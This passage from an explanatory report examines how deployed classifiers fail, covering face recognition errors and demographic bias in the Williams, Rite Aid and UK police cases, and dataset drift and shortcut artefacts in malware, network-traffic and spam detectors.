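| 0.7 | 299 | 228 | 57% |
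| 0.8 | 297 | 19 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 276 | 0 | 100% |

The "99.9% accurate" system in the first row ranks the wrong person first in 70% of searches. The second row gives another reason not to read scores as probabilities. For nearly a third of the people who were not in the gallery, someone else in it scored above 0.7.

The share of searches for people who are not in the database is uncertain, but it may be large. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 4,006 searches of two databases by Police Scotland, of which 81 (2%) led to a recorded match. Some of the others probably failed because the image was poor, or had results that nobody recorded, but a 2% success rate is still far below 99.9%.

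Some independent tests include searches for people who aren't in the database. NIST uses these searches to measure false alarms. A buyer needs that figure as well as the share of searches in which the correct face ranked first.

### Images from security cameras

Grother says that face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a set of limits on blur, lighting, resolution, head angle and several other things. Outside these limits, the software may miss people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that misses depend strongly on image quality.

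But a poor image can also produce false matches, which are worse for the person implicated. In an example from Grother, a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score when compared with a picture of someone else. Turning the head away from the camera increased both missed and false matches. Tiny images likely cause false matches because networks learn from much better pictures. This difference from the training images is a covariate shift, and the template computed from a tiny image may reflect the blur more than the face.

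The photographs in the Cognitec test were much better than this, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook most of the pictures that were out of focus. NIST's 2019 study of differences between demographic groups used 18.27 million images, and NIST says none came from video surveillance. These tests are good evidence of how face recognition performs on mugshots and passport-style photographs, but their results are closer to a best case for a frame from a shop's ceiling camera.

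Conditions affect accuracy even when the people being filmed cooperate. In the street test, the system recognised 84% of people one day in Oxford Street and 93% another day at Piccadilly Circus. All the filming took place in sunny weather, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones.

### Robert Williams

A security camera filmed the thief at a Shinola watch shop in 2018. Newsday (2024) reports that a face search wrongly returned Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match. Police then used his photograph in a line-up, obtained a warrant and arrested him in 2020.

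Both conditions that vendor tests tend to leave out may have contributed. The probe image came from security video, and the search covered only licence photographs, so it could not have returned the right person if the thief's photograph wasn't among them.

The line-up was not independent confirmation, though it may have looked like it. Face recognition finds people who look like the suspect, as EFF, a digital rights group, points out. If police put such a person straight into a line-up, a witness has good reason to choose him even if he is innocent.

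Suppose the top candidate from a search is the culprit 30% of the time, as in the first row of the table above. Suppose also that a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect whom police found by other means 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, raising the probability from 30% to 72%. But if the software chose an innocent suspect because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds by only 1.2, raising the probability to 34%, even though the witness is equally sincere.

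Williams sued in April 2021, alleging that the detective had misled the judge by leaving information out of the warrant application and that the city had no policy on how police should use face recognition. The ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented him, summarises these allegations in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. If the detective did leave that information out, the judge who was supposed to check the evidence couldn't have known how weak it was.

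White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024) reports that Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 in a settlement. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) states that the settlement isn't an admission of liability. It also commits the city to enforcing a new police directive on face recognition.

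The new rules bar police from arresting anyone on the basis of a face search alone. Police also can't hold a line-up based on a search unless other reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The second rule matters more for a case like Williams's. His arrest followed both a search and a line-up, so officers could have said they hadn't relied on the search alone.

MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* adds that officers must have training in the technology's risks, and that the city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until 2028. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) notes that Williams and the ACLU got some but not all of what they had hoped for, and that police can still run face recognition searches.

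There was another such case in the city. According to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, the police chief had already announced new policies in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly accused her.

### Rite Aid's list of suspects

Detroit's investigators had time to look for other evidence, but shop staff who receive an alert about a customer have a few minutes at most. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC's 2023 complaint describes how this went wrong.

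Rite Aid built a gallery of tens of thousands of images with the help of two contractors. Many were low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, according to the FTC. The company knew of a warning that a person's entry in the gallery was "not useful" without a good photograph. It set quality standards, but the FTC says it regularly broke them by using blurry pictures taken in low light.

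The software produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers to people whom staff had enrolled thousands of miles away, and it flagged one person at dozens of shops across the country.

Few of a shop's customers are on a list of suspects, so nearly every search could produce a false match, and a larger gallery makes one more likely. Suppose a chain's gallery has 30,000 people, the false match rate is one in a million per comparison, and a shop has 500 customers a day. The shop would get 15 false alerts a day. If it searched only for 300 people whom local staff had enrolled, it would get about one a week. Rite Aid's actual false match rate is unknown, but its poor photographs probably made the rate higher than one in a million.

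The company could have found this out. According to the part of the complaint quoted by Supermarket News, it didn't test the software's accuracy before using it. Security Magazine reports that the company also had no procedure for tracking false matches afterwards. A later version of the software let staff report a "bad match", but the company didn't make sure they did. Even without those reports, its own alert records should have raised doubts, because a shoplifter is unlikely to visit dozens of shops across the United States.

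Rite Aid's facial recognition system was more likely to give false alerts in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where White people were, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. Rite Aid also used the system disproportionately in areas where most people weren't White, which exposed more of their residents to errors. It isn't clear why the rate of false alerts was higher. The algorithm may have confused people in some groups more often, or the photographs of them may have been worse.

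Most enrolments carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant staff were to ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. The company's training covered false matches briefly or not at all, so a shop assistant who received an alert had little reason to doubt the match.

EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition* describes the settlement, which bans the company from using face recognition for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms it developed from them. ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* quotes Rite Aid as saying it was pleased to reach an agreement but "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the FTC's allegations were true.

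### Thresholds and differences between groups

The Cognitec test provides some of the strongest evidence on how errors differ between groups, because its gallery had equal numbers of images from each group. The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the gallery returned a match above the threshold, and how often a search for someone who was in the gallery found them.

| Threshold | White people, false match | Asian people, false match | Black people, false match | Black women, false match | Everyone, found if in gallery |
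|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Whether a higher threshold makes the system fairer depends on the measure. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 shrinks the gap between the rates for Black and White people from 39 percentage points to about five, but increases the ratio between them from about four to well over a hundred. The ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because the margin of error for White people is as large as the rate itself. The 39-point gap at 0.70 is much more certain.

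At a threshold of 0.90, the groups no longer differed in false matches, but they did differ in misses. The software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. That may be a good tradeoff for a police search, because a false match can make an innocent person a suspect, while the main harm of a miss is that the police lose a lead.

In these searches, the innocent person at risk is in the gallery and usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe. Grother's figures for another algorithm, which cover men aged 20 to 35, fit this pattern. At a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons, the actual rate was one in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland and one in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana. Men born in Poland almost never matched men born in Ghana. The false match rate in the gallery formula is therefore an average, and it can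 be far too low for a gallery that contains many people similar to the one in the probe.

Each group's share of the false candidates also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that if probes came equally from all six combinations of ethnicity and sex, Black women would make up 37% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. If the probes followed police arrest figures, which include relatively few women, Black women's share would fall to 9%.

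### The police database and its replacement

British police run about 25,000 searches a month on around 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The summary says that the software finds over 99% of people in the gallery at the setting police use. In the table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches were common enough for their rates to differ between groups.

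The real gallery is also about a hundred times the size of the test gallery. In the test, at a threshold of 0.85, 0.2% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery gave a false match. If this rate grew with gallery size as in the formula, it would be about 19% in the real gallery. This is only a rough guide, because the real gallery doesn't contain equal numbers of people from each group and real probe images are often of lower quality.

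The findings took a long time to come out. The Home Office received the first results in March 2024 and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Jones, 2026, *Police*). The government published the report in December 2025, alongside a consultation on police use of the technology (Association of Police and Crime Commissioners [APCC], 2025). In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had heard about the bias only the week before and was disappointed not to have been told earlier. Quinn reports that police and crime commissioners knew of nobody harmed by the bias, but put this down more to luck than to design.

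Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version of its software, and that several later upgrades have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). This is a fair defence of the company's current product, but it doesn't help anyone the old version matched wrongly.

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm made no errors on the same photographs at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981, because everyone in the gallery scored at least 3,981 and no stranger scored above 3,051. Group differences appeared only outside that range. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women.

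This is a great improvement, but the test had a small gallery and good photographs. It produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.08%. In a gallery a hundred times larger, that upper limit would be about 8%. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 might also close when the probes come from security cameras. The researchers warn that police may need to adjust the threshold for image quality.

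Whether a system counts as fair can depend on the size of the gallery. In the street test, a threshold of 50 and a gallery of 18,000 gave an expected false alert for one passer-by in 1,900. This met the British police guideline of fewer than one in 1,000, but the expected rate for Black women, about one in 375, did not. With a gallery of 1,800 and the same threshold, the rate for every group met the guideline. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no significant difference between groups, but it had only seven false alerts from three people, too few to show that the rates were equal.

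### The case for newer algorithms

Vendors and police have a good argument that face recognition has overcome its early failures. NEC's algorithm missed only 0.15% of people in a NIST test, with a false alarm in one search in 1,000, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Policing Insight counts 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard that miss fewer than 1% with false alarms held at 0.3%. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said in August that it had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with 12 million faces. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than with its 2025 algorithm.

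A system that gives a false alarm in one search in 1,000 against 12 million faces makes a false match in roughly one of every 12 billion comparisons. Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery of that size, and ten algorithms found him from pictures in which he was in deep shadow or had his head turned 90 degrees. They did poorly on only a few of the pictures he tried.

Differences between groups have also shrunk in the best systems. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites six suppliers whose systems had differences in false alarms too small for NIST to detect. The Cognitec results show that buyers can't assume this of every product, or of old versions of good ones.

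Better algorithms would have helped in both American cases. But Grother attaches conditions to the accuracy of face recognition. He says a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even then, he adds caveats such as twins.

If the culprit isn't in the gallery and police ask for the nearest faces without a similarity threshold, even a perfect algorithm will return only innocent people. A better algorithm searching a larger gallery may even make the human check harder, because it will probably find a closer lookalike.

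### Matches as leads

The other main defence is that a match only starts an investigation. The Home Office says results are intelligence and not evidence. It says a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each match by eye, and that they must always look for other evidence before acting. The ACLU's lawyer Phil Mayor accepts the same principle for Detroit, where police may still get a lead from the software and then do "old-fashioned police work".

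This policy is a safeguard if investigators follow it. An alibi or a phone record doesn't depend on the suspect's face, so it can expose an error that another look at the picture would miss. In Detroit, police followed the match with a line-up, which tested the resemblance again. Rite Aid instructed staff to approach customers without any investigation.

The visual check is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Policing Insight defends the algorithms by noting that people did far worse in two standard tests of face matching, with error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%. But the visual check relies on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Trained operators may do much better, but they see faces that the software has selected for their similarity. Like the reviewers who approved the false gun alerts, they also judge the same image that led to the software's error.

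Even a low error rate would matter because police search the British database 25,000 times a month. If half of those searches were for people who aren't in it, and the operator and the officer together wrongly approved a lookalike in 1% of that half, police would investigate the wrong person 125 times a month.

The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, and expected the work to begin by the end of March 2026. Inspectors could test the human check directly by submitting security-camera images of volunteers who aren't in the database and counting how often officers approve a match. They could also follow approved matches to see what other evidence officers looked for, and whether they found it before or after making an arrest.

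## Malware detectors and email filters

Detectors of malware, network attacks and spam face data that keep shifting, partly because attackers adapt when the detectors work. A malware writer can change a program in an afternoon and check whether antivirus products still recognise it.

Malware detectors and email filters are ordinary classifiers. Software turns a file, a stretch of network traffic or an email into a list of features. For an Android app, these might include the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. The classifier computes a score from the features, and the system blocks or quarantines anything above a threshold.

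Suppose a detector catches 99% of the new variants of a malicious program. An attacker who can test variants privately needs about 100 tries, on average, to find one that gets through. If he releases only that one, the detector catches none of what he releases. The 99% figure was correct for the test malware, but nobody had selected that malware to get past this detector.

AI-text detectors also face new kinds of text whenever a company releases a language model, but few companies release models to evade the detectors. Security researchers call all such changes concept drift, a broader term than concept shift as defined earlier. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) say that researchers testing a system should usually assume an adaptive opponent will look for its weaknesses.

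### Training on the future

Even without such an opponent, randomly splitting data into training and test sets is a poor way to test a malware detector. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts members of the same family in both sets. This inflates the detector's score, because it is tested on relatives of malware it trained on. Some training examples may also be newer than the test cases, which could never happen in real use.

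In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for Android malware. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and kept the share of malware at about 10%, close to most estimates for Android as a whole. As a proxy for the true labels, they counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three engines, which were about 13% of the collection they drew on.

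They tested two research detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. DREBIN adds up weighted features of an app, while MaMaDroid models which system functions call which others. In one test, they split the apps at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. In the other, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

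$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of malicious apps the detector catches, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of harmless apps it flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Split | Share of malware in training and test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| By date | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| By date | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

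With a realistic share of malware, testing by date lowered DREBIN's score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. When malware made up 90% of the data, the scores barely fell. The best result originally reported for MaMaDroid, an F1 of up to 0.99, came from data with a similar share of malware, 86%.

The bottom row isn't evidence that the detectors kept working, because a program that flagged every app would score about 0.95 on a test set with 90% malware and only 0.18 on one with 10%.

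Pendlebury and colleagues also warn about datasets whose malware and harmless apps come from different years. Android gains new system functions over time, so a model can separate the two groups by which functions existed when each app was written.

Neither detector was updated during the two test years, but companies do update their products, so the fall is probably larger than a customer would see. On the other hand, the researchers left out the apps on which antivirus engines disagreed, and those may well be the hardest to classify.

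### Both errors in one example

A hypothetical detector shows how the two errors combine. It catches 95% of malware from families it trained on and 20% of malware from new families, and it flags 5% of harmless apps. In the year after training, 60% of malware comes from new families.

With a random split, nearly every family has members in the training data, so the measured sensitivity is 95%. With a split by date, it is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20%, or 50%. Each test below uses 10,000 apps:

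| Split | Share of malware | Malware caught | Harmless apps flagged | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 8,550 of 9,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 99% | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 950 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 68% | 0.79 |
| By date | 90% | 4,500 of 9,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 99% | 0.66 |
| By date | 10% | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 53% | 0.51 |

A developer who made both errors would report a score of 0.97 for a detector that scores 0.51 in use. Correcting only the share of malware would still leave the measured sensitivity at nearly twice its real value. If the developer corrected only the dates, the test would contain so few harmless apps that false alarms would hardly show in the results.

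### Comparing detectors over time

A single score for two years also hides how fast a detector gets worse. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate the score for each month and take the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Here s₁ to s_N are the scores for the N months, and the first and last scores are halved. If the F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the AUT is (0.45 + 0.7 + 0.25)/2, which is 0.7.

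Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used the same features as DREBIN. MaMaDroid would have ranked first on the best figures in the original papers. DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months, so the better choice depends on how often the owner can update the detector. The researchers suggest that the neural network's internal features became outdated more slowly, but they don't claim that deep learning is more durable in general.

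The extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeats the work with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and again finds that biased tests inflate the results. It also includes case studies of malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced. Performance on other kinds of file may therefore not fall as much as it did on Android apps.

### Common flaws in security research

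Several of the same researchers then looked for such errors across the field. Arp and colleagues chose 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences and checked each for ten common flaws. Two reviewers read every paper, and a third helped settle disagreements.

Every paper had at least three of the flaws. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that would not be available in practice, such as data from the future. More than half tested their system only in the laboratory, used an unsuitable performance measure or failed to consider attacks on the model itself.

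The reviewers had to make judgement calls, and the papers' authors didn't accept all of them. The reviewers contacted 135 authors, and the 49 who replied agreed, on average, with 63% of the findings about their work. But all 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one of the flaws.

One experiment shows how unrepresentative data can produce a shortcut. AndroZoo, the public collection that Pendlebury and colleagues also used, takes apps from Google Play and several Chinese stores. Most of its apps come from Google Play, but an app flagged by at least ten antivirus engines has about a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. A researcher who samples without regard to the source will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from the Chinese stores.

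Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Sensitivity fell from 96% to 85%, while overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the model had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from, much as the chest X-ray models recognised the hospital.

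Some of the fall may instead be because malware that gets into Google's store is better disguised, but that explains the web address less easily. In 2019, researchers reported that a commercial antivirus model had a similar weakness, relying too heavily on features of harmless software.

Arp and colleagues found another artefact in a collection of code used to train models to find security holes. Of 116 snippets that reserved 32 units of memory, 115 were safe, so a model could use the number 32 as a sign of safety. At the same rate of false alarms, a simple linear model caught 96% of the faulty snippets in this collection, compared with 82% for the neural network they were examining.

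### Network classifiers and recording artefacts

Network traffic contains even more accidental cues, because each recording includes traces of the equipment that made it. In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues describe Trustee, a tool they built to find out which cues a model uses. It trains a decision tree to imitate the model's answers, then prunes the tree until an expert can read it. If a few simple rules reproduce nearly all the answers, the expert can check whether those rules are relevant to the task.

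They first examined a neural network that distinguished traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted private connection, from ordinary traffic. It received the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers reported scores of 99.9% or more. Trustee reproduced all the network's decisions with a decision tree that used only three bytes.

The cause was a difference in file format. The recordings of ordinary traffic included a block of hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings left it out, so their later bytes were in different positions. At position 49, these VPN recordings stored a code for the type of connection, while the ordinary recordings stored part of a hardware address. The tree separated most sessions by comparing these unrelated numbers.

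Changing the three bytes didn't make the network less accurate, because it could still use other artefacts. When the researchers altered the first 64 bytes, which are mostly labels added by the recording and transmission equipment, its average F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73. Altering the first 128 made the network about as accurate as a coin toss, though those bytes may also include some of the messages' content.

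Another model had a perfect score at detecting Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing part of its memory, but the test data contained as few as three examples. In all the recordings, the attacker had kept the connection open between requests, which gave the traffic unusually long pauses. When Jacobs and colleagues used the same attack tool to make 1,000 new examples in which they closed the connection after the server's reply, the model detected none of them.

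They also tested an intrusion detector on real traffic from a university campus in California. In the detector's original data, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. Each packet carries a counter that falls by one at every router it passes, so the model could use the counter to tell where a packet had come from. On campus, it recognised none of 1,344 attempts to overload a server and only 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for openings.

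Some of the campus labels may have been wrong, because they came from a conventional intrusion detection system, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain why all 1,344 were missed. Jacobs and colleagues caution that their cases don't represent the whole field, because they could study only models with public code and data. Models whose developers publish neither might be better or worse.

Arp and colleagues found an even simpler artefact in a recording of an attack on household devices. All harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, and the number of packets rose sharply. A rule that only counted packets caught 99.6% of the attack traffic with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 88.2% for a complex set of neural networks. The researchers don't recommend the rule for real networks, where an attack would be a tiny part of the traffic.

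Collecting the data again can remove a known artefact. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes models that relied on the same packet counter, because it had a single value for nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic. After the researchers changed the collection to remove this cue, the retrained models used another, the limit on incoming data that a machine sets at the start of a connection. The researchers collected the data again to remove that cue too, and then found no other obvious shortcut. This approach needs a network on which researchers can generate traffic at will, and it removes only the cues they recognise.

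*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for shortcut features in network data, and *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) finds that such features still account for much of the measured performance of encrypted-traffic classifiers.

### Exchange Online in April 2025

Apart from the commercial antivirus model, the detectors described so far were research models. Microsoft's Exchange Online, an email service for organisations, uses a machine learning filter on real mail. In April 2025, the filter misclassified legitimate messages as spam twice within a week.

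The first incident lasted from 22 to 24 April and mainly affected emails with links to Adobe, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. Microsoft said its machine learning model had flagged the messages because they were too similar to spam. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam* adds that users got warnings about malicious links they had supposedly clicked.

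On 25 April, the day after that incident ended, the filter began sending messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder. Microsoft again said that the model had misjudged legitimate messages "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks" (quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*). Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's notices, still listed the fault on the morning of 1 May, Japan time. Microsoft then fixed it by restoring the previous model, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).

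Microsoft didn't say which features of the messages caused the error. Its explanation would fit any legitimate message flagged as spam, because a filter flags a message only if it resembles spam in some way the model measures. Spammers often benefit from sending mail from Gmail accounts and linking to well-known companies, because recipients trust both. If many of them did so that spring, a model trained on recent spam could have learned to treat the Gmail address or the Adobe link as a sign of spam. That would be a shortcut created by the spammers' choices, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

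The repair suggests that the new model contributed to the Gmail incident. If the previous model handled the same mail properly, a sudden change in people's emails can't have been the whole cause. Microsoft could have found the problem by running the new model alongside the old one, without acting on its results, and comparing how much Gmail each flagged. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft ran such a test.

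A similar case had occurred in December 2024, when Exchange Online flagged customers' outgoing mail as spam. Microsoft attributed this to a recent change to the model that filters outgoing mail, according to AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024).

Ordinary rules can also block legitimate mail. From 5 to 12 February 2026, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule about web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated attacks. Ubiratã Online's *Exchange Online flags legitimate emails as phishing* reports that Microsoft said its criteria kept changing because spammers had got better at avoiding detection. Replacing the learned model with rules would not have solved the problem, because both need frequent changes to keep up with attackers,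 and any change can start to block legitimate mail.

### The cost of retraining

Retraining is the obvious response to drift, but a model needs correct labels for the new data. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several ways of keeping DREBIN and MaMaDroid up to date over the two test years. In the rows for 1% and 10%, people labelled only the apps about which the model was least certain each month, a method called active learning. The scores are the AUT for F1:

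| Method | Apps for people to label or check | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Retrain monthly, label 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Retrain monthly, label 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Retrain monthly, label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| No retraining, set doubtful apps aside | 10,283 (DREBIN), 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 0.72 | 0.28 |

For DREBIN, labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the benefit of labelling them all. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% would take about nine days over the two-year period, while labelling everything would take 900 days, which is longer than the period itself. Active learning is therefore worth the effort, although even the fully retrained DREBIN stayed below the 0.91 from the random split.

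A company can get cheaper labels by copying the verdicts of other antivirus products, but those verdicts take about a year to stop changing. If the company retrains its model every month on fresh verdicts, the model will learn some of their early mistakes. If it waits for the final verdicts, the model will always be about a year behind. Either way, the model can't learn to recognise malware that the other products never catch.

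Retraining may also give attackers a chance to plant misleading examples in the new training data. Arp and colleagues include this attack, called poisoning, among those developers should test for.

### Drift alarms and abstention

A drift alarm is meant to tell the owner when retraining is necessary. One method, which Kan and colleagues adapted to neural networks, uses conformal prediction. It gives each new app a number for how badly it fits the class the model has chosen, and compares this with the same number for known members of the class:

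$$p=\frac{\text{number of known members that fit at least as badly}}{\text{number of known members}}$$

Suppose the model calls an app harmless, but only two of 1,000 known harmless apps fit that class as badly as this one does. Then p is 0.002, and the system can withhold its verdict. If many apps in a month get such low values, the owner has a reason to retrain the model.

This method can raise an alarm without new labels, but it detects only apps that the model scores as unusual. Malware that closely imitates harmless software gets a high p. The alarm is therefore better at detecting new kinds of malware than malware written by someone who has studied the detector. To find that malware, the owner has to check a random sample of the apps the model classified as harmless, which again requires labelling.

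Abstention has the same limit, because setting aside apps when confidence is low does little about errors the model makes with confidence. In the last row of the table, abstention improved DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.72, though people would have had to check about one app in seven. MaMaDroid's score fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Without updates, MaMaDroid had missed 5,689 malicious apps and wrongly flagged only 274 harmless ones, so its main problem was missed malware.

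Setting a case aside also makes someone wait. A user can usually do without a new app for a day, but a quarantined email may be urgent. During the February 2026 incident, problems with Microsoft's unblocking process delayed the release of messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*.

In a more recent incident, faulty spam rules made Microsoft's servers reject some mail to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses rather than keep it in quarantine, according to Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived*. The messages weren't in recipients' junk folders, so recipients could learn of a missing message only if the sender noticed that it had bounced and contacted them another way.
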